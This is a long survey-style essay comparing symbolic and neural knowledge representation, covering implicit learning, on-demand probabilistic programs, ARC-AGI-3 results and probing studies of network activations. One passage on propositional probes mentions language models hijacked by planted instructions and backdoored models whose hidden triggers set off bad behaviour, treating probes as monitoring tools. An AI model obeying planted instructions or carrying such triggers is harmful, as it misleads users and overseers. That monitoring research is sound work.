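In general, a question can be written as a set of conditions joined by "and", where each condition is a list of alternatives joined by "or". If each condition is false in at least one starting situation, the statement being asked about follows from the knowledge exactly when it holds in every situation on the resulting list. A "no" is always right, even for unsafe questions, because the program has found a real counterexample. For the common class of Horn questions, whose conditions have the form "if A and B, then C" or "A and B are never both true", *n* + 1 starting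 situations are enough for a world described by *n* basic statements. The list is never longer than the number of starting situations times the number of cases in the shortest description of the knowledge as "either this case, or that case, and so on".

In *Reasoning with Characteristic Models*, Kautz and colleagues (1993) found that an exponentially shorter list of situations can exactly replace some sets of Horn rules. These lists also make it easy to find explanations for an observation, a task that is NP-complete (so probably intractable) with the rules.

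In *Learning to reason*, Khardon and Roth (1997) let a learner interact with the world for a while, then judge it only by how well it answers questions. The learner can therefore store its knowledge in whatever form suits those questions. For some kinds of knowledge, this lets it efficiently answer questions that no known method can answer efficiently from a logical formula.

The restrictions are severe. The results cover only logic without "for every x". Some stores still need impossibly long lists, and computing the extra situations for a new kind of question is hard in general. One algorithm that learns the lists needs a teacher who can say whether a given situation is possible and give a counterexample whenever the algorithm's guess is wrong. The list of evenings is also very different from a set of weights, because anyone can read it and each entry is exact. So Khardon and Roth give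 a good reason to doubt that a formula is always the best form for knowledge, but they don't show that a large language model uses a better one.

### Chairs, stools and tree stumps

Browning and LeCun's other main argument is that much of what people know has no sharp boundaries. A network that has learned to recognise chairs places images of chairs near one another in a high-dimensional space and scores a new object by how close it is to that cluster. Suppose it scores an armchair 0.98, a bar stool 0.55 and a tree stump that somebody is sitting on 0.45. A store with a yes-or-no predicate Chair, cut off at 0.5, puts the armchair and the stool in one class and the stump in the other, although the stool's score is much closer to the stump's. No inference rule can recover the scores from those classes. Skills lose even more when put into words, because a cyclist can describe only a little of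 what she does to stay upright, and nobody learns to ride from the description alone.

A logician could store the score too, since logics with degrees of truth exist. But the score is a summary of perhaps thousands of numbers, which also record that the stool is tall, wooden and a bit unsteady. Someone could write down each number as a statement about a unit in the network. The result would be in logical form and lose nothing, but it would be about as readable as the file of weights and have none of the advantages McCarthy hoped for.

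But losing information is sometimes the purpose. Many tax offices treat people as residents once they have spent 183 days in the country, regardless of how much at home they feel there. Arithmetic also requires exact distinctions, since (3 − 2) − 1 is 0 and 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. A system that treats the two expressions as similar is wrong. Browning and LeCun grant that symbolic AI excels here. The argument from graded content is therefore strong for perception and everyday categories but weak for law, accounting and mathematics, where people have deliberately drawn sharp lines.

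### What happened on ARC-AGI

If symbol use can be learned, networks should eventually do well on tasks that seemed to require explicit rules. ARC-AGI is a useful test of this because its creator, François Chollet, proposed it partly as a benchmark for program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits a few examples. In the original puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet long argued that ordinary deep learning would fail at these puzzles and that a system would need to search through explicit programs.

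By 2025 the evidence was mixed. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that year's main theme was the refinement loop, in which a system uses feedback to repeatedly improve a program for one puzzle. Some entrants evolved written programs, as Chollet might have hoped. Others refined the weights of very small networks, with 7 million parameters and no earlier training, and got competitive results.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grids with unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, recalls that every leading model scored below 1% at launch, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, later reported scores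 of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use its maker's own memory features.

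The gap between these two scores mostly shows that it helps a model to keep what it has already worked out. On the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep, while the adapter also preserves hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning can still consist of words, so the gap is not clear evidence that hidden learned states work better than written notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar feature, which OpenAI used with an earlier model, as keeping the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out for itself, between steps. That model had scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the improvement to keeping the reasoning and summarising older material.

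Astra did write and run code, but ARC Prize reports this only for a third setup, PRO-LONG, which gave it a place to do so. There it built small software libraries for individual games, including a maze solver that it extended to handle combat and moving patrols. Neither the 62.7% nor the 99.9% comes from that setup, so Astra reached both scores without the external program search that many people had thought necessary.

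Defenders of symbols can find plenty to like in Astra's notes, which ARC Prize describes as compact symbolic models of each game, with the mechanics stated as logical rules in a shorthand that Astra made up as it went along. One note records the turn, the player's coordinates, that the player is carrying nothing and that it is facing west. Another lists changes to make in order, such as extending one mechanism to length 3 and then retracting another to length 2. A symbolist can say that the best player of these games wrote its knowledge down in symbols, much as Newell and Simon would have predicted. Goel complained in about 2021 that the two camps insist on reading the same system in opposite ways, and they could do the same with Astra.

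Astra's notes support Browning and LeCun's view that symbol use does not have to be built in, since ARC Prize gave Astra no notation or inference rules. The notes also fall short of what Lenat or McCarthy wanted. Astra writes them for the game it is playing, and the network itself reads them back and infers what follows, rather than a separate program with fixed rules. They do suggest that a capable learner finds it worthwhile to put some things into exact symbols. But the games, as ARC Prize points out, have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, so they are much more like arithmetic than like deciding whether a tree stump is a chair.

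## The case for translating only when a question arises

People who favour translating an AI system's knowledge into logic only when a question requires it want exact inference without the enormous labour of writing everything down first. In *Lecture 18*, Juba and Li (2015) estimate that common sense consists of 10 to 100 million pieces of knowledge. Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected such facts from volunteers, had about 450,000 in 2002 and 1.1 million in 2014. Juba and Li estimate that the job might take a hundred years at that rate.

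### Using a rule without writing it down

Khardon and Roth's program answered questions from a list of evenings, but the list had to record for every evening whether each of the four friends came. Real observations have gaps. In *Implicit Learning of Common Sense for Reasoning* (2013), the computer scientist Brendan Juba proposed a way to reason from incomplete observations and any rules people have already written, without writing down the rules learned from the observations.

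In a longer version of the work, *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012), he illustrates the idea with an aviary. A visitor knows that the birds there fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time she notices that most of the birds don't seem to eat fish. She can infer that most of them fly, although neither rule gives the number of penguins.

Suppose she makes notes on ten birds and then asks a program whether the birds in this aviary fly. For each bird, the program puts her observations into the two rules and the question, simplifies them, and searches for a proof that the bird flies.

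| Number of birds | Eats fish? | Flies? | Does the program find a proof that it flies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | No | Not seen | Yes |
| 1 | Not seen | Yes | Yes, because she saw it fly |
| 1 | Yes | Not seen | No |
| 1 | Not seen | Not seen | No |

For each of the seven birds that left the fish alone, the proof has two steps. The bird doesn't eat fish, so it isn't a penguin, and therefore it flies. The search succeeds for eight birds and fails for two. The visitor has to choose a tolerance, ε, the share of failures she will accept. At ε = 0.2 the program allows two failures in ten and answers yes, but at ε = 0.1 it allows only one and answers no. That "no" would mean only that too many searches failed, and the two remaining birds may still be able to fly. The one that ate fish might be a pelican, and the other was behind a bush.

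In effect, the program has learned the rule that a bird in this aviary either flies or doesn't eat fish. Her notes confirm this rule for eight of the ten birds, and together with the two written rules it implies that a bird flies. But the program only counts proofs and never formulates the rule.

Each search must be bounded, because an unrestricted one could take far too long. One of Juba's bounds limits how many intermediate statements a proof may hold at once. With a limit of *s*, search time grows at most in proportion to the length of the written rules times *n* to the power 2(*s* − 1), where *n* is the number of basic statements. A tight limit makes the program miss some proofs, and a missed proof counts as a failure, so the program errs towards answering no.

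### What a "yes" is worth

A rule learned from examples will have exceptions, so the answer can't be certain in the way a theorem is. Juba uses a weaker standard from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who called a statement (1 − ε)-valid if it is true with probability at least 1 − ε for a case drawn at random from a given source. The guarantee has two further numbers, a margin γ and a risk of error δ, and it requires

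m = (1 / 2γ²) × ln(1/δ)

observations, drawn independently from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program then answers no if what the visitor asked about follows in fewer than 1 − ε − γ of all cases. With the same probability it answers yes if some unwritten rules would complete a proof within the bound, and the observations visibly confirm those rules at least 1 − ε + γ of the time. Between these two levels it may answer either way.

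With ten observations and a 5% risk of error, the margin is about 0.39, so the yes in the aviary is good evidence only that more than about 41% of the birds fly. A margin of 0.05 takes 600 observations, but 600 is enough however many things the visitor might have noted about each bird and however many rules the program has. The total time is the time for one search multiplied by the number of observations.

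Translating only when a question arises takes little computation because the rule is never written down. An efficient way to find explicit rules that fit most of a set of imperfect examples, even simple rules that join several conditions with "and", would also solve a learning problem that has been open for decades. Rader, Mocanu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic*, note that current evidence suggests the problem is intractable. Juba avoids it by answering directly from the examples.

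The guarantee holds even if the gaps in the observations depend on the facts. If the penguins hide underwater at feeding time, the visitor's notes on them will be blank, and every blank counts as a failure. But the guarantee would no longer hold if she made notes only on birds that perch near her, because her ten birds would not be a random sample of the aviary.

A more serious limit is that the observations must visibly confirm the unwritten rule. If visitors never see what the birds eat, the method can't use a true rule about their diet. For the same reason, it doesn't supply assumptions about things nobody has observed. Juba and Chakraborty (2015), in *Lecture 19*, give the example "Unless I have reason to believe otherwise, my office stays as I left it." They add a separate mechanism for such defaults, but it brings paradoxes. For example, the rule "if you can't prove A, conclude A" makes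 A provable exactly when it isn't.

Vaishak Belle and Juba later extended the method to part of first-order logic in *Implicitly learning to reason in first order logic* (2019). *Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs* (2023) extends it to agents with beliefs about one another's beliefs. Rader and colleagues extend it to measurements known only to lie within some range, using a fitness watch as their example. The watch computes stress as the heart rate minus 5 × (blood oxygen − 90), and alerts the wearer if the result is above 50. One reading, with a heart rate of 92 and oxygen of 99%, could mean a stress level of only 47, so it doesn't prove that stress is above 50. Another has no oxygen value, but it still gives a proof because its heart rate is above 100 and the formula never subtracts more than 50, since oxygen can't exceed 100%. Two of the three readings give a proof,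 which is enough at the tolerance of 0.4 that the paper uses.

Rader and colleagues also wrote the first working implementation and tested it on standard optimisation problems, which involve finding the best value of some quantity under constraints. They compared it with IncaLP, a program that first learns the constraints explicitly. The implicit method was much faster, and the gap grew with problem size. When the data were noisy, it still returned an approximate solution, while IncaLP often found no set of constraints. They tested against only one other program, on one kind of problem, but the results suggest that the theoretical advantage can hold in practice.

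Juba's method shows that a system can use a rule it never writes down, but this supports the middle view less directly than it may seem. The system's learned knowledge consists of observations that somebody has already recorded in a fixed vocabulary, such as "eats fish: no", not weights. A system that keeps its knowledge in a neural network also has to produce the vocabulary.

### A small program for each situation

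In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), Lionel Wong, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues get the vocabulary from a language model. They propose representing a piece of thinking as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices. The program has three parts: a model of how the situation could have come about, the evidence, and a question.

Suppose Alice has beaten Ben in a tug-of-war. A small program might make each of them strong or weak with equal probability, let the stronger one win, and toss a coin if they are equal. An inference engine runs this a thousand times and discards the runs Ben wins, which leaves about 500. Alice is strong in about 375 of those, so the probability that she is strong is 75%. The same 500 runs can also show how often she would beat a newcomer, Carol (about 63% of the time), and the two answers are consistent because they come from one model.

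Now someone mentions that Ben had hurt his shoulder. The program has no variable for injuries, so it can't use the information. Wong and colleagues think this is what has held such models back, since nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to a match. Reasoning from everything one knows at once would take an infeasible amount of computation, most of it irrelevant. They instead have a language model write a new program for each situation.

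Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe how this works in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. The language model first turns the evidence and the questions into formal expressions, leaving terms such as "strength" undefined. It then writes down relevant background in English, for instance that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which quantities depend on which others. It uses all this to write a program that defines the missing terms. At most stages it produces several candidates, and a scoring step that also uses the language model picks the best. The only test of the final program is whether it runs. An ordinary inference engine then computes the answers, much as in the example of Alice and Ben.

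They tested the system on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, and asked people and the system the same eight questions about each story. The questions included how strong an athlete was, how much effort she had made in a particular match, and who would win the next one. In the first experiment, with 78 participants, the stories described in full how everything worked. In the second, with 80, they only named the relevant factors. For the third, 20 people made up extra details that would change their own predictions, and another 20 judged the expanded stories. When one added detail was that Ness had taken an energy drink, the system wrote a program that multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3.

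In all three experiments, the system's answers generally matched people's answers about as closely as two random halves of the participants matched each other. The language model alone, Llama-3.1-70B, was usually further from people's answers, whether it answered directly or reasoned in words first. The difference was largest in the third experiment, clear for canoe racing, and very small for biathlon. When the model alone went wrong, it often gave too much weight to surprising results. If a fast athlete lost once to a slow one, it might reverse its estimates of both, even though the other results supported the original ones. A program with explicit assumptions about strength and effort can explain one odd loss as a bad day.

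The comparison wasn't quite even, though. When the language model wrote a program for canoe racing, its instructions included finished programs for biathlon and tug-of-war, and tug-of-war has almost the same structure as canoe racing. When it answered alone, it saw only the story and the instructions that the human participants got. Some of the system's advantage may therefore come from good examples rather than from running a program. The results also measure how closely the answers resemble people's, not whether they are right. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and Wong and colleagues expect that leading reasoning models would do better without help but would also write better programs. They leave open which effect would be larger.

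The errors the researchers found by reading the programs are more relevant to translation. When told, for example, that Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4, the system often failed to carry the injury forward to later matches until the researchers gave it ready-made functions for "before" and "after". It could rearrange the concepts it had seen in its examples, but it struggled to invent new ones. An inference engine can't repair such a mistake, just as the solver couldn't repair the one about the flat in Milan.

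### Sentences made of vectors

Both methods go directly from learned knowledge to formal statements. In *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an intermediate form. He argues that machines should be able to write things worth keeping as well as read, and that they should write in a medium better suited to them than English. He calls the elements of this medium quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs. They replace words with vectors and sentence grammar with a graph, a set of points joined by links.

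The sentence "Greg lives in Italy" might become three points, one each for Greg, living and Italy, with links that mark who lives and where. This is like the knowledge graphs that Lenat and Marcus discussed, except that each point holds a vector that a network has learned. The vector for "lives" could lie between residing in a country and staying there, which would suit a man who has a flat in Milan and spends half the year at sea. The vector for Greg could contain details that would take a paragraph to put into words. The links would still distinguish "Greg teaches Maria" from "Maria teaches Greg".

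In *QNRs*, Drexler complains that natural language has an impoverished syntax and a vocabulary that isn't differentiable. The second complaint resembles Browning and LeCun's objection to logical modules, since training can adjust a vector slightly but not a word. He imagines large shared collections of QNRs that a system could search by similarity of meaning. In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, he adds that QNRs would complement opaque networks, which would still be used to act skilfully and talk fluently.

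QNRs would be a lasting store, so they don't amount to translation on demand by themselves. But they would give a translator input that already has parts and roles, leaving it only to turn vectors into exact terms when a question requires them. That step is still difficult, because applying an inference rule requires determining whether "Italy" in one statement is the same thing as "Italy" in another, and two vectors are only more or less similar. Further training might also change how a network interprets the stored vectors, whereas a line of logic stays readable as long as its terms are documented.

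Drexler's proposal is mainly a prospectus, so the case for it rests on what existing techniques seem to make possible, not on a finished system. Astra's symbolic notes on its games aren't evidence against the proposal, because the setup allowed it to keep only text.

### Answers that contradict each other

If a system writes a new translation for every question, two translations may disagree. Wong and colleagues found that the language model sometimes wrote in its background notes that the team with the higher average speed is faster, then produced a program that didn't take an average. Suppose one program averages the rowers' speeds and another adds them, and a team of three rowers with a speed of 4 each races a team of two with a speed of 5 each. The pair wins 5 to 4 under the first program but loses 12 to 10 under the second. Each program is consistent, but someone who asks about the same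 race twice could get opposite answers.

Wong and colleagues couldn't have seen this problem in their experiments, because each simulated participant used a single program for all eight questions about a story. They claim coherence only within one such program, and they suggest that human minds work the same way. That is plausible, but people who rely on a machine may reasonably want it to be coherent across programs too.

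Better translation wouldn't entirely remove the difficulty, because it also arises in Juba's method, which involves no translation. Suppose an aviary has six equally common species and the program's tolerance is 0.2. With enough observations, the program answers yes when asked whether a bird there is something other than a finch, because that is true of five birds in six, or 83%. It gives the same answer for parrots and each of the other four species. It also answers yes when asked whether every bird belongs to one of the six. All seven answers are correct by the program's standard, but together they are contradictory. Juba proves the general point that errors can add up. If six premises are each false in one case out of six, a conclusion that depends on all of them may be false every time.

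The contradiction is a problem only for someone who saves the separate answers and reasons from them as if they were certain. Someone who asks directly whether a bird belongs to none of the six species will get a no, because the program goes back to the observations and finds no such bird. Wong's system should therefore answer related questions with one program, which it can do if it knows in advance which questions are related.

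A system that translates on demand often won't know whether a new translation contradicts an earlier one. It could save each translation and check new ones against it, but after enough questions it would have built up a logical store, with the search problems that come with one. Even a permanent store doesn't guarantee consistency. Cyc's engineers divided their statements into contexts, called microtheories, and required them to agree only within a context. A curated store therefore has a smaller advantage than it first appears, which is that contradictory statements stay where somebody can find them, whereas contradictory translations may never exist at the same time.

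### Questions nobody asked

That difference matters even more to an auditor. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and an inspector wants to know whether it treats people differently based on where they were born. If the system stores its knowledge as explicit logic, she can search for every rule that mentions place of birth, including rules that no application has yet triggered. If it translates on demand, she has no stored rules to search, so she has to think of the right question, and she learns only what the translation for that question contains.

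*Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (Juba, 2019) has since removed part of this objection by showing how certain kinds of proof search can identify explicit rules while looking for a proof. The user gets the answer and the learned rules behind it, and the inspector could read and challenge those rules. But the program finds only rules that help answer the question at hand, so a rule that would matter to next year's applicants remains unwritten until one of them submits an application.

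She could also ask the system thousands of questions in advance, perhaps using another program to generate them. For a narrow task such as lending, that might cover most of what matters. Reading a store of explicit statements has limits too, since nobody can read tens of millions of them or foresee everything that follows from them. Tools that decode a network's activations might reveal some of what she didn't think to ask, if they prove reliable.

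For many uses, such as predicting a canoe race, none of this is a serious drawback, and translating on demand takes much less work than curating a store of explicit knowledge. It becomes serious when people have a right to know the rules before they are judged by them. A bank required to publish its lending criteria could not do so with a system that works out each criterion only when an applicant's case requires it.

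## Whether network activations have symbolic structure

A program can translate a network's knowledge into statements much more easily if the network's activations already have parts that correspond to the parts of a statement. Fodor and Pylyshyn had to argue for such parts mainly from what people can think and say, but researchers can now look for them directly in the activations of a trained network.

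### The binding problem

Networks often represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations. On the simplest account, the vector for a sentence is the sum of the vectors for the concepts in it. Suppose "cats" is [1, 0] and "dogs" is [0, 1]. If we leave out "chase", which adds the same vector to both sentences, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both sum to [1, 1]. The sum shows which animals are present but not which one is chasing the other.

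In cognitive science, the binding problem is the question of how a network represents which thing fills which position. Chalmers gives the example of a researcher who finds the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system. The system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

A network that used a separate vector for every pairing, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, would need one for each word in each position, as Fodor and Pylyshyn complained. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a solution that needs fewer separate vectors, the tensor product representation. Each position, or role, gets its own vector, and multiplying that vector by the vector for whatever fills the role binds the two.

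Let subject be [1, 0] and object be [0, 1]. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second, which gives a small grid. "Cats" as subject gives a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and "dogs" as object gives a 1 in the bottom right. Adding the grids gives the whole sentence:

```
cats chase dogs       dogs chase cats

     1  0                  0  1
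     0  1                  1  0
```

To find out who is chasing, one multiplies each row by the subject vector, number by number, and adds up the results. In the left-hand grid, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, which makes [1, 0], the vector for "cats". In the right-hand grid, the same steps give [0, 1], so the subject is "dogs". If the role vectors are not perpendicular with length 1, one has to multiply by a slightly different vector, but this still recovers the subject exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

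### Fitting an equation to a network

Smolensky offered tensor products as a way to design networks, but he also raised the possibility that networks might learn such representations by themselves. More than thirty years later he helped to test this. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied ordinary networks that nobody had designed to use tensor products. They assumed that a network's vector E for an input has the form

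E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the vector for a filler, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication that produced the grids. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, since a network has no reason to keep its numbers in neat rows and columns.

The researchers specify which fillers and roles each input contains, and a program adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors. They then replace the network's vectors with the equation's on new inputs and run the rest of the network. If it still gives the right answer, the equation has captured what the rest of the network needs.

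The researchers started with small networks that reverse a list of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. They trained ten copies, all of which got every test list right. Nobody knew what these networks used as roles, so the researchers tried five possibilities.

| How the role is defined | Role of M in Q M Z C | Result for the reversing networks |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | Second | Poor |
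| Position from the right | Third from last | Nearly as good as both positions together |
| Both positions together | Second and third from last | At least 99.98% correct in every copy |
| Neighbouring letters | Between Q and Z | Worse than both positions together |
| No positions | Same as every other letter | Very poor |

The failures show that an equation of this kind can't fit just anything. The neighbour scheme did worse than the winning scheme even though it had 729 roles and the winning scheme had only 21. The equation is also strict. If roles count from the left, then the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, has to equal the vector for V M Z. Nothing forces an ordinary network to satisfy this. When the researchers trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, the scheme without positions worked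 well.

They repeated the exercise with four kinds of network and three tasks. When it used both positions, the equation averaged more than 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other.

### From letters to language models

A language model has a vector for each piece of text at each layer, but no single vector for a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector of the full stop at the end of a sentence contains information about everything before it, so they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. They did this for seven open language models, the oldest from 2019. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was always right, even when they replaced the full stop's vector with the equation's vector.

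For sentences with more varied grammar, word positions counted from both ends of the sentence fitted the activations much better than grammatical roles. So the activations at the full stop seem to encode something closer to an ordered list of words than to a parsed sentence.

That another network can read a vector doesn't prove that the language model uses it. The researchers therefore gave one of the seven, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, six tasks of its own:

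- working out sums such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choosing the first valid conclusion from two premises
- predicting the output of a short Python program
- putting a sentence into the passive
- putting a sentence into the present tense
- turning a sentence into a question

This time they replaced the model's vectors in every layer, for every part of the prompt that varied between problems. GPT-OSS still got nearly as many answers right as before. Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points.

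The roles that worked best were specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of x". Each vector had to include the earlier words and their roles as well as its own word. The equation did worse on all six tasks when it included only the vector's own word.

### Editing one part

Because the equation treats a sentence as a sum, it predicts how to change one part without changing the rest. To move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", you subtract "polite" bound to its role next to the object and add "polite" bound to the same role next to the subject. GPT-OSS should then behave as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". It did so 98% of the time when the researchers moved adjectives this way in the present-tense task. They also changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change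 the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of that type worked 97.8% of the time. The average success rate across all 31 types of edit they tried was 90.3%.

These edits showed that GPT-OSS spreads structure across the sentence. Editing the vector at one word was usually enough to swap that word for another. To move a word to a new role, the researchers also had to edit the vectors at other words, and success fell substantially if they didn't. In a line of logic such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), by contrast, the words and the structure are in the same place.

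The fitted equation could still have memorised cats-as-subject and cats-as-object as separate items. McCoy and colleagues checked by leaving some pairings out of the fitting, for example every list with C in third place, and then testing the equation on those pairings. If the network had no systematic way of binding letters to positions, the equation would place the unfamiliar letters no better than chance. Three unfamiliar pairings can be arranged in six ways, so it would be right one time in six. The equation did much better than chance for nearly all the networks, including all seven language models. It also did better than chance on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, but not on arithmetic.

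### Who supplied the structure?

The results are impressive, but the researchers had to supply the roles. They knew the roles because they had generated the inputs from templates, and nobody has such a list for an ordinary conversation. The tasks were also simple enough for a short conventional program to solve perfectly. GPT-OSS-20b is small by 2026 standards, and the experiments need access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't run them on the leading closed models.

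The equation may also contain more structure than the network. If a network counts positions only from the left, an equation that counts from both ends will still fit, because the count from the right can go unused. McCoy and colleagues accept this. They claim only that some equation of this form fits, not that the network calculates tensor products, and they point out that several rival schemes for binding vectors are special cases of the same equation.

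Another weakness is that their measure of success counts right answers rather than agreement with the original network. GPT-OSS chose the right conclusion in 76% of the logic problems, and a replacement that also scores 76% could fail on different ones. That matters if the aim is to describe this network, including its mistakes.

Networks often perform poorly on new combinations, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with the evidence above. In a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic representations only for the combinations it was trained on. They compare this with word2vec, an older program that learned a lookup table with one vector for each word. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the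 one for "woman", was close to the vector for "queen", but the table would have had no sensible vector for "queen" if the word had never occurred in the training text.

This affects how strongly the hidden pairings support the case for networks. The researchers hid them from the fitting program, not from the network. The test shows that the network's representations are systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking about abilities, and a network that makes mistakes when the word "hedgehog" appears in a new position doesn't yet have the ability they meant.

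### Reading out boards and propositions

Other researchers instead try to read statements out of activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied probes to two language models, BART and T5, as they processed stories about beakers. For each beaker, the probe used the activations at the words that introduced it to select among propositions about the amount and colour of the liquid it held at the end of the story.

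The best-known example of this kind uses the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and others trained a network only to predict legal next moves, using 20 million games written as lists of squares. The training data didn't describe the board, but they found that probes could read the board position from the network's activations. The next year Neel Nanda and others showed that very simple probes were enough if they labelled the pieces "current player's" and "opponent's" instead of black and white. The network had learned a useful way to represent the pieces, but probably not the one a person would have chosen first.

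These simple probes use a separate direction for each combination of square and colour, 192 in all. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced them with a probe that has one vector per square, one per colour and a way to bind the two. It matched their 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. When the original probes were compressed to about the same size by a generic method, their accuracy was only 85%. The vectors for neighbouring squares also tended to be similar, although the network had never been given a board as input.

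When Lee and colleagues changed a piece in the network's internal board, the predicted moves also changed to match, with almost no errors. But edits based on the old, separate directions worked about as well, so this experiment doesn't favour either description. Lee and colleagues decline to claim that the network itself represents the board with tensor products.

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) may have come closest to reading logical form directly from a language model. They built probes to decode WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Their method first identifies the concept at each word, then compares the words within a "binding subspace", a part of the activations in which "Greg" resembles "nurse" but not "physicist". They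 trained the probes on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

The decoded propositions also stayed true to the text in three tested situations where the model's answers misrepresent it: when an instruction planted in the input hijacks the model, when a hidden trigger from training sets off bad behaviour, and when gender stereotypes distort the answer. If the text says Greg is a nurse but the model answers that Laura is, the propositions decoded from its activations may still correctly identify Greg.

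The method needs a fixed list of possible predicates and properties, and the 2024 version of *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* calls this a closed world. Decoding a proposition also doesn't show how the system uses it. Chalmers stresses that a system could represent a claim as true, as a goal, or as a supposition in an if-then argument, and those differences can matter more than the claim.

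A newer test suggests that language models don't always represent the full state of a situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined stories in which objects move between seven boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes at the last word of the story couldn't consistently recover the contents of all the boxes. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better probe might find what this one missed. But the result makes sense, because the Othello network needs the whole board to predict every legal move, while a language model is usually asked about one box and can look back at the earlier words to answer.

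### Sparse ANDs and ORs

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) make a much bolder claim in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They report that they can rewrite the inference logic of many kinds of network as a short list of AND and OR patterns. For a language model, they choose ten words or phrases in a prompt, mask every possible combination of them, and record how strongly the model predicts a particular next word each time.

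Suppose the model's score for "Rome" is 5 when both "the capital of" and "Italy" are visible, 1 when only "Italy" is visible, and 0 otherwise. The score is then 1 point for "Italy" plus 4 points for "the capital of" AND "Italy". An OR pattern adds its points when at least one of its phrases is visible. Ten phrases allow about two thousand patterns, but Zhang and colleagues found that between 10 and 79 mattered, depending on the model. A formula with the 100 strongest patterns reproduced the outputs for all 1,024 masked versions with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

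A formula with enough AND patterns can reproduce any table of 1,024 numbers exactly, so the match alone is not surprising. The small number of patterns needed is more interesting, though it comes partly from the fitting method, which minimizes their total weight.

A short list of patterns doesn't have to mean symbolic structure, either. Zhang and colleagues trace the short lists to two conditions. On average, the score has to rise as more of the prompt becomes visible, and the rise has to be smooth. A model that adds a fixed number of points for each visible word meets both conditions and would need only one pattern per word. Yet such a sum can't represent who is chasing whom.

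The method can't address the binding problem, because it fits a separate formula to each prompt and tests it only on versions of that prompt with words masked. Masking words can't turn "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats". A formula that links inputs to outputs also doesn't describe the activations in between. Zhang and colleagues concede that their explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" of the network.

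There is evidence that the patterns aren't accidents of one prompt or one network. In photographs of people with glasses, for example, a list of 100 common patterns covered 83% of the important ones in each picture. But complicated patterns, which look most like real logical conditions, were less reliable than simple ones. When two image networks were trained on different halves of a dataset, the second shared more than 70% of the first one's single-part effects, but only about a third of the effects that involved six parts.

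### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules of thumb, rather than one general method. One unit in the paper responds to results between 4 and 6 and pushes the model towards the answer "5". Such units could together solve 47 + 36 without any one of them doing the addition. If one unit promoted answers in the eighties and another promoted answers ending in 3, their combined effect would pick out 83.

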